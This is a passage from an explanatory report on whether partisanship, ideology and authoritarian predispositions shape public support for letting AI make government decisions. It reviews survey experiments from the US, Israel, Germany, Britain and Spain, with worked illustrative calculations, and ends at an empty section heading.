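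## Partisanship and ideology

The out-party hypothesis is that people would rather have their own party's official than an AI, but would rather have an AI than the other party's official. The reasoning is that in a bitterly divided country, an AI may look like the only decision-maker that belongs to neither side, so even voters with no special liking for algorithms may prefer one to an official from the party they oppose.

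The choice model from the street-closure example shows what the hypothesis requires. Suppose a voter gives human control weight h and agreement weight e. She expects her own party's official to agree with her (1), the other party's official to disagree (−1) and the AI to take no side (0).

| Decision-maker | Score | With the cyclist's weights (h = 6, e = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Own party's official | h + e | 10 |
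| Other party's official | h − e | 2 |
| AI | 0 | 0 |

The voter prefers the AI to the other party's official only if e is larger than h, meaning she cares more about getting her way than about having a human in charge. The cyclist cares more about having a human in charge, so he prefers even an official he opposes to the AI, though by 2 points instead of 10. A researcher could truthfully report that people like him view AI more favorably when the other party holds the office, but they still wouldn't give the office to an AI.

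### An AI to set interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets a base interest rate that affects what Americans pay on their mortgages and car loans. In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel asked about 2,500 Americans whether they would support letting AI set this rate (*Ad Machina*, 2025). Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. So the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that a Republican president had chosen Powell and others that a Democratic one had.

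People who read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell supported AI more than people who read that a president from their own party had appointed him. This experiment is the best evidence for the hypothesis so far because it varied the appointing president's party while keeping the job and the person the same. The polls on replacing politicians never varied whom the AI would replace.

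It is less clear which of the two messages changed people's minds. *Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve* describes a survey of 5,205 American consumers in which most Republican-leaning people thought the Fed favoured Democrats, and most Democratic-leaning people thought it favoured Republicans. If the participants in the AI experiment already had similar suspicions about Powell, many of them would have believed the out-party message before receiving it. Partisanship would still explain the difference, but mainly because people lost interest in AI on learning that the chair was on their side, rather than because they turned to AI on learning that an opponent was in charge.

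The experiment also varied Powell's apparent partisanship but not the AI's. DiGiuseppe and colleagues think AI attracts people because it seems apolitical. But a Republican who had just read that Biden appointed Powell may have wanted any alternative to him, and might have been as happy with a panel of economists or a fixed formula.

### Counting only the people who changed their view

Some participants will have ignored the message about Powell or already made up their minds about him. The average difference between the two groups therefore understates the effect on people whose view of him did change. The complier average causal effect (CACE) is an estimate of the effect on only these people, called compliers, who would see Powell as an opponent after reading one message and as an ally after reading the other.

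In the following invented example, each message goes to 1,000 people, who then rate their support for AI from 1 to 5.

| Message (invented data) | See the chair as an opponent | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The other party's president appointed him | 700 | 2.68 |
| Your own party's president appointed him | 400 | 2.50 |

Average support differs by 0.18 points. A computer chose who read which message, so without the messages about the same number in each group would have seen the chair as an opponent. The gap of 300 people must therefore come from the messages, and 30% of participants are compliers. If the messages did nothing to the other 70%, the whole 0.18 comes from the compliers:

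*CACE = difference in support ÷ share of compliers = 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6 points*

The researcher can't identify the 300 compliers individually, because each person read only one message. The calculation also assumes that nobody comes to see the chair as an ally because the other party's president chose him, and that the messages affect support for AI only by changing how people see the chair. A Republican who reads Biden's name might instead become annoyed with the government in general, and want AI for that reason. If 0.06 of the 0.18 points came from such annoyance, the true effect on compliers would be 0.4 points (0.12 ÷ 0.30), and the researcher would have overstated it by half.

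The size of the real effect is uncertain because three versions of the abstract give different figures. In the version of July 3, 2025, DiGiuseppe and colleagues reported a CACE of "over 45%", without a unit. In a conference version of *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern reported a rise of 35% of a standard deviation when people are "led to believe" that the chair is an out-partisan. That could mean everyone who read the out-party message or only those who believed it. In another conference version, DiGiuseppe reported a CACE "as large as 60%" of a standard deviation, with a range of uncertainty from 27% to 94%.

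The 45% is probably also a share of a standard deviation, since both of the other figures are. A 45% relative increase would instead take support from, say, 20% of people to 29%, and an increase of 45 percentage points would take it to 65%. The 35% is harder to interpret. If it were the average effect over all participants and 60% were the effect on compliers, then 58% of participants would have changed their view of Powell (35 ÷ 60), which seems a lot for a reminder of who appointed him. It may instead be an effect on compliers (CACE) from a different analysis.

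All three figures fit inside the range from 27% to 94%, so they needn't contradict each other. If 100 people were lined up by how much they support AI, with most bunched around the middle, a rise of 35% of a standard deviation would move someone from the middle past about 14 others, and a rise of 60% would move her past about 23. These changes are substantial, but they don't show that anyone preferred the AI to Powell, because a person whose support rises from 2.0 to 2.6 on a five-point scale is still against the idea.

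The result also dates from a time when people could easily associate Powell with either party. In January 2026, after a year in which Trump had repeatedly attacked Powell for not cutting interest rates, YouGov (2026) asked Americans which of the two they would trust more to set rates. Among Democrats, 76% chose Powell and 1% chose Trump, while Republicans preferred Trump by 40% to 17%. A reminder that Trump first appointed Powell would hardly have turned those Democrats against him. Powell has since left the post, according to Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, and Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to replace him. Researchers can't repeat the experiment truthfully with a chair whom only one president has chosen.

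### Officials and journalists from the other side

In two other American experiments, people chose directly between an AI and humans from their own or another group. They did not prefer the AI to the humans from the other group in either experiment.

*Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studied groups defined by race and gender. In October 2020, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey asked 970 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine applying for welfare and to choose who should check their applications. Each person saw three pairs of reviewers. Each reviewer was either an algorithm or a government official with a stated race and gender. Reviewers' training ranged from less than one year to six years.

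People chose officials about 10 percentage points more often than algorithms. Black respondents clearly preferred a Black official to the algorithm, but had no clear preference between the algorithm and an official of another race, although Gaozhao and colleagues had predicted they would favour the algorithm. Women responded similarly to male and female officials when the alternative was an algorithm, and white respondents did not favour officials of their own race.

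The sample included too few Black respondents to rule out a modest preference in either direction. Race also differs from party. A Black applicant may fear discrimination from a white official of her own party, and a Republican may not care how a clerk votes if the clerk only checks that the form is complete.

Respondents' expectations help explain why they didn't prefer the algorithm. They thought officials were more likely than algorithms to treat applicants equitably, and about equally likely to apply the rules consistently. The out-party hypothesis requires respondents to see the algorithm as neutral, and these expectations suggest that few did. Respondents cared more about training than about either kind of identity. A reviewer with five or six years of training was about 30 points more popular than a novice, so if the effects simply add up, a well-trained algorithm would be about 20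 points more popular than a novice official.

The other experiment did use party loyalties, but it was about news. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (2025), Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues recruited 2,011 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and showed them five pairs of invented Facebook posts. The posts came from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a made-up outlet called "AI News", which supposedly worked without human involvement. Half of the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read. The table shows how often they chose posts from each kind of source, where 50% would mean the source made no difference.

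| Source | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

Zoizner and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer AI to the other side's outlet, but the gaps between the last two rows are small and could easily be due to chance. The prediction also failed for abortion and immigration, the most divisive topics, where a neutral source should have been most welcome. Even people who generally trusted AI rated AI News no better than the other side's outlet. CBS, which is also neutral, did better than AI News, so participants did like neutral news but wanted it from humans.

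AI News was unfamiliar, and people might distrust any outlet they have never heard of. To separate this from distrust of AI, the researchers also varied the author. People were about 10 points more likely to choose a post when it named a human author instead of an AI, and posts with AI authors did poorly even when a familiar outlet published them.

In the choice model, a tie means that h and e are about equal, so dislike of the other side roughly cancels the preference for humans. These two experiments therefore fit the weaker form of the hypothesis, in which people are more willing to choose AI when the alternative is an opponent, and count against the stronger form. Perhaps people would favor AI more when they can't escape the decision-maker. A Democrat can avoid Fox News, for example, but not the interest rates that the Fed sets.

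### Hostility and the wish for someone above parties

If voters want AI to make decisions because they strongly dislike the other side, those who dislike that side most should be the most eager to take decisions away from politicians. Engler, Bantel and Leemann (2026) looked for this pattern in Germany, with human experts in place of AI, in *Affective polarization and the support for populist and technocratic governance*. Between October 2022 and January 2023, they surveyed 2,000 voters who supported one of the six main parties in parliament. To measure hostility, they asked people to rate how much they liked each party's supporters from 0 to 100, then subtracted each person's lowest rating from the rating they gave their own party's supporters. Someone who gives fellow Social Democrats 80 and gives their lowest rating, 10, to supporters of the far-right AfD has a hostility score of 70.

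Among supporters of most of the non-populist parties, more hostile people were more likely to agree that Germany would work better "if political decisions were left to experts", whereas among AfD supporters they were keener on referendums. In every party, more hostile people were also more likely to think that everyone would agree on what is best for the country if they knew enough. Someone who believes this has good reason to want the most knowledgeable people to decide, and less reason to tolerate parties bargaining over decisions.

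This supports one step of the argument for the out-party hypothesis, which is that dislike of opponents goes with a wish for someone above the fray. It also shows that the wish isn't universal, because the AfD's supporters wanted more power for voters. The next step, from experts to AI, is weaker. In König's German survey, people who wanted experts to run politics were no keener on AI in politics than others who liked AI equally well. Engler and colleagues' survey is also a single snapshot, so some third thing, such as following politics closely in a bad year, could produce both the hostility and the faith in experts. (Hostile respondents did not value democracy less. If anything, they rated free elections, the rule of law and a free press as more important than others did.)

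### Left, right and risk

Many studies compare how willing the left and the right are to rely on AI without considering who holds office. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, expected conservatives to be warier because psychologists have often found them more sensitive to threat and uncertainty. In their first study, 400 Americans rated how comfortable they would be relying on AI. An increase of one standard deviation in social conservatism was associated with being 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases and 0.19 less comfortable with AI that drives cars. More conservative people also thought these uses were riskier, and among people who saw the same risk, conservatism no longer made a clear difference to comfort.

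In the second study, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatives trusted it less with tasks that have serious consequences, such as flying a plane, but not with trivial ones, such as recommending a film. The difference on serious tasks was only 0.04 standard deviations, which is far too small to predict a person's politics. Almost all the tasks were consumer or business uses of AI, and the main exception was predicting which offenders will commit another crime.

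Castelo and Ward also tried to win conservatives over. They wrote one argument for AI in health care about fair access to treatment, and another about reducing infections, which they expected to appeal to a conservative concern with purity. After the fairness argument, conservatives were less supportive than liberals. After the purity argument, support had no clear relationship with conservatism, but only because liberals had become less enthusiastic. Whether a poll finds a gap between left and right could therefore depend on how it introduces AI, even if conservatives' views stay the same.

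### Israel during the judicial crisis

Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024), in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis about using AI in government. The survey ran from April 3 to 5, 2023, a few months after the most right-wing government in the country's history took office. Its plan to weaken the courts had led to large protests. So few respondents called themselves left-wing that the researchers combined them with centrists, many of whom also opposed the government. The table gives the average answers for this combined group and for right-wing respondents.

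| Rating | Centre-left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards AI (0 to 100) | 58 | 50 |
| Warmth towards the government (0 to 100) | 12 | 49 |
| Fear that AI's decisions would harm them or their family (1 to 6) | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| Fear that the government's decisions would (1 to 6) | 4.58 | 3.42 |
| Support for AI in government decisions (1 to 6) | 3.14 | 2.85 |

The centre-left felt far warmer towards AI than towards the government and feared AI much less, as the out-party hypothesis predicts. The right felt about the same towards both, even though their own side was in government. The two groups felt very differently about the government, but the centre-left's support for using AI in government was only 0.29 points higher than the right's, and both averages were below the scale's midpoint of 3.5.

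Gur and colleagues then looked for what predicted support within each camp. Among the centre-left, people who felt less able to influence politics were slightly more supportive of AI, which suggests that AI appeals partly to people who feel shut out of power. Fear or dislike of the government did not clearly predict support once the analysis accounted for people's other answers. This is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because the analysis included more than two dozen overlapping measures, and when several measures capture nearly the same thing, each can look unimportant.

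The survey can't separate the effect of being left-wing from that of being in opposition, since the same people were both. Some of the gap between the camps may also come from religion rather than from power or openness to new things. Secular rightists supported AI more than religious ones did, and the Israeli right is on the whole more religious than the centre-left.

### Does the side out of power favour AI?

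The Israeli result suggests a rule that whichever side is out of power is keener on AI. A survey in Toronto, also from 2023, linked support to conservatism instead. That could fit the rule, because the centre-left Liberals governed Canada at the time. But conservatives governed Ontario, and the city itself went from a centre-right mayor to a left-wing one that summer. A Toronto resident's side could be in power at one level of government and out of power at another, so the rule makes no clear prediction there unless the survey question specifies which government would use the AI.

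American surveys since the 2024 election don't fit the rule well. *Support for AI Development (2024)*, a project that measures American opinion every day, found that Republicans overtook Democrats in support for developing AI in December 2024, a month after winning the presidency and both houses of Congress, and stayed ahead afterwards. In the Heartland poll of late 2025, when Republicans controlled the federal government, young conservatives supported letting AI control public policy much more than young liberals did.

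| Survey | Place and date | Governing side | What people rated | Keener side | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelo and Ward | US, published December 2021 | Unclear | AI for tasks such as driving and diagnosis | Liberals | Can't tell |
| Gur and colleagues | Israel, April 2023 | Right | AI in government decisions | Centre-left | Yes |
| Toronto survey | Canada, 2023 | Centre-left nationally, right in the province | Support for AI | Conservatives | Depends on the government |
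| *Support for AI Development* | US, from December 2024 | Republicans from January 2025 | Developing AI | Republicans | No |
| Heartland poll | US voters under 40, October and November 2025 | Republicans | AI controlling most public policy | Conservatives | No |

(The governing side is unclear for Castelo and Ward because the White House changed hands in January 2021, and they may have run some of their surveys before then.)

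*Support for AI Development* raises the opposite possibility, that partisans favour a powerful new technology when their own party is in power. That would make sense if people see AI as a tool, which they would rather have in their own side's hands. The two clearest cases in the table contradict one possible way to reconcile the findings, which is that the side in power likes AI that serves the government and the side out of power likes AI that would replace it. Gur and colleagues mostly asked about AI as an aid to government, and the opposition was keener. Heartland asked about taking power away from lawmakers, and it was the governing side's voters who said yes.

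A proper test would follow the same people through a change of government. Suppose that while the left governs, 20% of its supporters and 30% of the right's would let AI make policy, and that the right then wins an election. If only ideology matters, both figures should stay the same. If being out of power matters, as the rule predicts, the left's figure should rise and the right's should fall, say to 28% and 24%. The surveys in the table can't show such a shift because they compare different people answering different questions.

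The rule's failure doesn't overturn the Fed experiment, which concerned one official and one decision. Being "out of power" is much vaguer. A young conservative may be delighted with the president and still loathe Congress, the courts and the civil service. If he imagines AI replacing them, his answer to Heartland fits the out-party hypothesis. But unless researchers ask people whom they had in mind, the hypothesis can explain almost any result.

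### The task and the question

Some of the conflict must come from researchers asking about different things. The conservatives in Castelo and Ward's studies worried about crashes and wrong diagnoses. But Heartland found conservatives more favourable than liberals to AI that governs. If perceived risk were the whole explanation, they should have been especially hostile, because few tasks have more serious consequences than running a country. Young conservatives may differ from older ones, and AI was far more capable and familiar in 2025 than in 2021, but the wording of the questions could also account for much of the difference. Someone who wants less government has a reason to support taking power from lawmakers even if they don't trust AI.

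Even within government, the task seems to matter. Gur and colleagues cite two American studies. In one, conservatives were more favourable than liberals towards the government's use of automated decision systems. In the other, which was about policing, liberals were more supportive of AI. Support also varied with whether a local sheriff or the FBI would use the AI, and whether it would review officers or predict crime. The researchers suggested that liberals may accept AI in policing because they think the police are more biased now, even if they don't believe that AI is unbiased.

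That would be a form of the out-party hypothesis in which the disliked group is a profession. It also makes the labels "left" and "right" less useful than they seem. A conservative who trusts the police but distrusts the welfare office could oppose AI in policing and support it in welfare, so a survey that covered only one of them would give a misleading picture of his views.

### Whether AI itself takes a side

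The out-party hypothesis assumes that people see AI as neutral. In the choice model, the AI scored 0 because the voter expected it to side with her as often as against her. Suppose the cyclist is a conservative who thinks that AI leans left, and puts its agreement with him at −0.5. The AI's score falls to −2 (4 × −0.5), while an official from the other party scores 2. A liberal with the same weights who puts AI's agreement with her at 0.5 would score it 2, the same as an official from the party she opposes. Different views of AI's politics could therefore produce a gap between left and right even if both sides felt the same about human control and about their opponents.

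Zoizner and colleagues cite several studies in which AI systems leaned left, though they add that people tend to overlook the biases of machines. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) ran a conjoint experiment in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluated economic policies, including whether to cut interest rates. A Republican who knew of such findings might not see an AI at the Fed as a neutral replacement for Powell.

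Politicians have also made the issue more visible. The Trump administration issued an order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and the memorandum that implements it requires the AI systems federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, as forumai explains in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. Warnings about political bias in AI can reduce support, as they did in the experiment on chatbots' perceived bias.

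Perceived bias can't easily explain the Heartland result, though. Young conservatives had more reason than liberals to suspect AI of favouring the other side, yet they were about twice as likely to support giving it control of policy. They may not have heard the claim that AI is biased, or may not have cared. They may also have pictured an AI that agreed with them, since the question was about a better, future AI.

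Expectations of AI seem to matter in both Israeli camps. People who thought AI's decisions in government would be fair, equal and safe were more supportive of using it, even when their other answers were the same. Each extra point on the six-point scale for these expectations was associated with 0.29 more points of support among the centre-left and 0.39 among the right. But Gur and colleagues note that the two camps may mean different things by fairness. A right-wing Israeli and a left-wing one could both support AI because they expect it to be fair, then disagree about whether its decision on the courts was fair.

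## Authoritarian predispositions

Political psychologists ask people whether it matters more for a child to be obedient or self-reliant to learn something about them that party and ideology do not show. People with an authoritarian predisposition put obedience and order first, so they might welcome AI that makes and enforces decisions. Surveys in Britain and Germany support this for AI that watches or polices people, but there is much less reason to think that authoritarians would let AI govern.

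### Obedient children, stiff sentences and strong leaders

The best-known measure is the right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale, which the Canadian psychologist Bob Altemeyer introduced in 1981. It combines submission to established authorities, aggression towards people those authorities want to punish, and attachment to convention. Researchers still use it; PRRI's *Inside the Authoritarian-Christian Nationalism Link*, for example, draws on a version that the organisation gave to Americans in 2025.

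Since 1992, American election surveys have measured authoritarian predispositions less directly, with questions about which of two qualities is more important for a child to have, such as independence or respect for elders. The British Social Attitudes survey uses six statements about law, order and morality to place people on a scale from libertarian to authoritarian, and a separate set about wealth and business to place them on the left or right.

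| Measure | What a high scorer would agree with (paraphrased) |
|---|---|
| RWA | Only a mighty leader can rid the country of radical ideas and sin |
| Child-rearing questions | It is more important for a child to be obedient than self-reliant |
| British libertarian-authoritarian scale | People who break the law should get stiffer sentences |
| British left-right scale | The government should not redistribute income to the less well off |
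| Social dominance orientation (SDO) | Some groups belong at the top of society and others at the bottom |
| Questions about strong leaders | It would be good to have a leader who can ignore parliament and elections |

A trade unionist who wants to tax the rich, lengthen prison sentences and bring up obedient children is left-wing on Britain's left-right scale and authoritarian on its libertarian-authoritarian scale. Her SDO score, which measures preference for hierarchy between groups, may be low if she thinks bosses and workers should live under the same strict rules. She may also oppose any leader who ignores parliament, because she believes in obeying the law. A man who raises his children to question everything may still tell a pollster he would like a strong leader, because he is tired of a deadlocked parliament.

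Surveys don't always separate authoritarian predispositions from support for authoritarian government. PsyPost reported that researchers who polled 8,248 American adults in 2025 used a question about having a strong leader to gauge authoritarian leanings. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) found that support for authoritarian systems of government is more common on the right. Pew measured the kind of government people want, so its finding doesn't show how many of them have the predisposition.

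The political psychologist Karen Stenner distinguishes authoritarianism from conservatism, arguing that conservatives dislike change while authoritarians dislike difference. A sweeping reform that made everybody follow the same rules could therefore appeal to an authoritarian and dismay a conservative.

The choice of measure matters for research on AI because some of the statements overlap with what researchers want to explain. Someone who wants harsher sentences will probably like anything that helps the police catch criminals, whether or not it uses AI. If that person also approves of police facial recognition, both answers may reflect the same attitude. The child-rearing questions avoid most of this overlap, which is why Stenner relied on them.

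### What threat does

In *The Authoritarian Dynamic* (2005), Stenner claimed that the predisposition has little effect until a threat activates it. She mainly had in mind threats to unity, such as bitter public disagreement or leaders who have lost people's confidence. Under such threats, authoritarians demand conformity and punishment. When society seems calm and united, they are not much less tolerant than anyone else. We can write a simple version of this as:

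*support for a strict measure = a + (b × predisposition) + (c × predisposition × threat)*

Suppose that predisposition and threat each run from 0 to 1, and that a is 40%, b is 5 points and c is 30 points. In calm times, 40% of the most libertarian people and 45% of the most authoritarian support the measure. Under the greatest threat, support stays at 40% among the libertarians but rises to 75% among the authoritarians. A pollster who asked only in a calm year would find the 5-point gap and conclude that authoritarianism hardly matters.

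Some psychologists think threat can cause authoritarian attitudes, not just trigger existing ones. *The acceptance of Covid-19 tracking technologies* presents right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) as an ideological response that helps people cope with threat and anxiety. If so, a high RWA score partly reflects how frightened someone is at the moment, which makes it a poorer guide to a lasting trait. The same article cites research in which people high in RWA supported surveillance more strongly when they perceived a terrorist threat, but this could happen whether threat causes authoritarian attitudes or only triggers them.

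In a more recent study of 59 countries, *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected*, Dolan (2025) reported that people who felt threatened by dangers such as crime, poverty or political instability were more likely to support authoritarian government, and that the link was stronger on the right. This fits the idea that threat affects some people more than others. But being on the right isn't the same as having the authoritarian predisposition, and crime and poverty are not the threats to unity that Stenner emphasised.

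### Two opposed predictions

Authoritarians have good reasons to like AI that enforces rules. It can apply the same rule to every case without fatigue or pity, and it can catch people whom officials would miss. If the government introduces the system, using it also means going along with the authorities.

Other parts of the predisposition make authoritarians less inclined to support AI. Ministers, judges and police officers have always made these decisions, so replacing them with software breaks with convention. The authorities that authoritarians respect are also people. *Attitudes Towards Rape and Their Determinants Among Men, Women and Non-Binary People*, a Polish study, summarises Altemeyer's account, in which those high in RWA think authorities are allowed to break the rules they have made for everyone else. Someone who believes that has little reason to want a machine that would treat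 a police chief like any other suspect.

Gur and colleagues describe a similar tension on the right as a whole, where people tend to respect authority and order but also to resist change and uncertainty. Flanders and Nungsari argue that traditional values can make people sceptical of AI if they see it as a threat to the moral order, or optimistic if they associate it with national strength and discipline. In their data, the group of countries with the most religious and traditional values had the most favourable average view of AI, even though people there were not especially optimistic about science. Because this comparison is between countries, it doesn't show that more traditional people within each country like AI more.

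The choice model helps show when each prediction should hold. In the street-closure example, a resident gave up the official only if getting the decision she wanted mattered more than half as much to her as human control. The same condition applies to a voter who wants strict decisions and must choose between a strict AI and a lenient official, although she would most prefer a strict official.

Suppose human control has a weight of 6 for her. If strictness has a weight of 2, she keeps the lenient official, as the parent did. If a threat raises that weight to 5, the AI wins by 5 to 1. An authoritarian might therefore hand power to a machine if she felt threatened and thought that the humans in charge had gone soft. (If she came to see the AI as an authority in its own right, losing the official would matter less to her, and she would need less of a push.)

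### Surveillance, cars and robots in Germany

In *'AI Takeover… doesn’t sound that bad!'*, Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022) examined how authoritarianism relates to attitudes towards AI in an online sample of 1,027 Germans. More authoritarian people were much more favourable towards AI in surveillance and slightly more favourable towards AI in autonomous vehicles. Authoritarianism had no clear relationship with attitudes towards AI in robots.

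Asbrock and colleagues had expected authoritarians to be ambivalent about technology, with both positive and negative attitudes, and the results supported this. The result for robots could therefore hide two tendencies that cancel out. In an invented example, suppose that each step up in authoritarianism raises both enthusiasm for technology and worry about it by 0.2. If each unit of enthusiasm adds 0.5 to a person's rating of robots and each unit of worry takes off 0.5, the total effect is:

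*(0.2 × 0.5) − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0*

Authoritarians may rate robots the same as everyone else on average because their greater worries and greater enthusiasm cancel out. If so, a campaign that eased their worries without reducing their enthusiasm would make them keener on robots than other people are.

The strong result for surveillance matches the prediction about order, and Asbrock and colleagues explain it that way. However, a person can approve of AI surveillance without giving up human control. Police or intelligence officers usually decide whom to watch and how to respond, and AI makes their authority more effective.

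### Eight uses of AI in Britain

The most detailed evidence comes from the British Social Attitudes survey. In *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (July 2025) analysed how members of a national research panel rated eight uses of AI. For each use, people chose one of four answers on how beneficial it would be and one of four on how much it concerned them. The researchers subtracted concern from benefit to get a net score from −3 to +3. Someone who finds facial recognition very beneficial and is not at all concerned scores +3. Someone who finds it very beneficial but is also very concerned scores 0, the same as someone who sees no benefit and has no concerns, so the net score can hide the kind of ambivalence that Asbrock and colleagues found.

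The table compares the most libertarian third of respondents with the most authoritarian third, and the most left-wing third with the most right-wing. Each third has about 1,080 people. The last column shows how much the net score changed with each extra point on the 1-to-5 authoritarianism scale, after Sippy and colleagues controlled for left-right position, ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education.

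| Use of AI | Libertarian | Authoritarian | Left | Right | Change per point of authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.52 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | +0.40 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | +0.21 |
| Large language models | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.10 |
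| Robotic care assistants | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.02 (unclear) |
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.05 (unclear) |
| Driverless cars | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.17 |

Authoritarians were much more positive than libertarians about police facial recognition. On welfare, they thought the benefits slightly outweighed the concerns, while libertarians thought the opposite. But authoritarians were more negative about driverless cars, so they don't simply like AI more than other people do. The German study found a small difference in the other direction for autonomous vehicles, and we can't tell whether this is because the studies differed in country, year or questions.

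Right-wing people were more positive than left-wing people about every AI application surveyed except driverless cars, with the largest gaps on welfare and facial recognition. The two sides often saw similar benefits, but the left worried more. About 35% of each side thought mental health chatbots would be beneficial, but 68% of the left were concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right. On facial recognition, 63% of the left and 45% of the right worried about false accusations. On welfare decisions, 23% of the left and 8% of the right worried about discrimination.

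These results seem to conflict with Castelo and Ward, who found that American conservatives were warier of AI. However, their results on cars and medical diagnosis concerned social conservatism, while the British left-right scale is about economics. British authoritarians and American social conservatives were both more negative about driverless cars than other people were.

The controls suggest that much of the left-right gap on facial recognition comes from something other than economic views. After the controls, each point further right on the left-right scale, which also runs from 1 to 5, raised the score by only 0.18. At that rate, the left-wing and right-wing thirds would have to be almost 4 points apart on average (0.7 ÷ 0.18), the entire length of the scale, to produce the raw gap of 0.7. Right-wing people must therefore differ from left-wing people in other ways that affect their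 views, and authoritarianism is the obvious candidate. Economic views matter more on welfare than on facial recognition, with each point further right adding 0.32, compared with 0.40 for each point of authoritarianism.

Even so, a person's politics is a weak predictor of their views. Together, these characteristics accounted for 16% of the variation in scores for facial recognition, 9% for welfare and 5% or less for each of the other uses.

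### Less worried, but not expecting better results

Respondents also picked specific benefits and concerns from lists. If authoritarians liked AI in welfare because they expected better results, they should have been more likely to pick speed and efficiency as a benefit. In fact 52% of them did, compared with 55% of libertarians. The gap was wider for large language models (50% against 62%) and driverless cars (25% against 40%). Facial recognition was the only use for which authoritarians were more likely to see this benefit, by 91% to 86%. (The report's opening summary gives the opposite impression, that authoritarians are generally more likely to see benefits in speed.)

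Authoritarians differed from libertarians more clearly in worrying less about bias and errors. 9% worried that facial recognition would discriminate against some groups, compared with 25% of libertarians, and 47% worried about false accusations, compared with 61%. On welfare, 31% thought AI might be less accurate than professionals, compared with 39% of libertarians.

Their approval therefore doesn't seem to reflect a general willingness to trade human control for faster services. They may expect AI to catch more criminals and refuse more claims, which people who want strict rules would like. Sippy and colleagues similarly suggest that authoritarians like facial recognition in policing however the police use it, and credit it with benefits because they like its purpose. But the survey didn't measure how strict people expected the AI to be, and it included no lenient system for comparison.

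### Authoritarians and laws on AI

Sippy and colleagues asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws that prohibit certain uses and guide all uses were a popular choice among both authoritarians and others, but less so among authoritarians. This may seem surprising, since authoritarians want strict laws for other people.

| Would feel more comfortable with | Libertarian | Authoritarian | Left | Right |
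|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations on AI | 77% | 67% | 76% | 70% |
| Assurance from a government regulator | 58% | 54% | 58% | 55% |

With the same controls as before, each extra point of authoritarianism multiplied the odds of choosing laws by about 0.81. In a group where 77% choose laws, one extra point would lower that to about 73%. Authoritarianism had no clear effect on whether people chose a regulator's assurance. Having basic digital skills multiplied the odds of choosing laws by about 1.7, which would raise the share choosing laws from 67% to 78%, and a higher household income had nearly as large an effect.

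The comparison is harder to interpret because the question was about comfort. Someone already happy with police facial recognition may leave the box for laws unticked because he needs no reassurance, even though he would vote for such a law. Respondents could also choose more human involvement and control in AI decisions, which is more relevant to who would cede a decision, but Sippy and colleagues did not compare authoritarians and libertarians on that answer.

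*Las preferencias ciudadanas hacia la regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en España* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) found that more authoritarian people in Spain were less supportive of regulating AI to reduce its social, economic and ethical risks. The best ideological predictor of support was whether people preferred state intervention to a free market. The paper concludes that Spaniards see regulation as social protection rather than a tool of authoritarian control. That could explain why authoritarians are less keen on it, since they want the police to be able to restrain other people, and a law that limits facial recognition, for example, would restrict the police.

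### Attitudes to ChatGPT

A chatbot doesn't punish people, so it offers little to someone who wants AI to keep order. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, studied attitudes to ChatGPT among 472 adults in Serbia, and then among 117 more Serbs and 112 Germans. They reasoned that authoritarians' dislike of ambiguity might lead them to distrust ChatGPT, but their formal hypothesis was that authoritarians would like it.

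In the first sample, men who scored one standard deviation higher on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) were 0.21 standard deviations less positive about AI in general and 0.32 standard deviations more inclined to see ChatGPT as a risk to people's thinking. Among women, RWA had no clear link with positive attitudes to AI, but higher scorers were slightly more inclined to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity (0.13 standard deviations). According to the study's abstract, women with higher RWA scores had more positive views, but these estimates do not support this.

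Germans higher in RWA were more ambivalent. They had more negative attitudes to AI and were more likely to see ChatGPT as a risk to thinking, but also more likely to see it as a useful learning tool. The three links ranged in size from 0.22 to 0.25. In the second Serbian sample, RWA had no clear links with any of these attitudes.

These results are tentative. Jovančević and colleagues recruited many participants through social media, and the first sample was 72% women with an average age of 25. They also removed statistically insignificant links from their model and describe the analysis as exploratory, so some of the remaining links may be due to chance.

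In the British survey, by contrast, authoritarians were slightly more positive than libertarians about large language models. This result deserves more weight because the survey had far more respondents, drawn from a panel designed to represent the public. But the authoritarians were much less likely to think that these models improve speed and efficiency, so their approval was hardly enthusiastic.

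### From policing others to governing everyone

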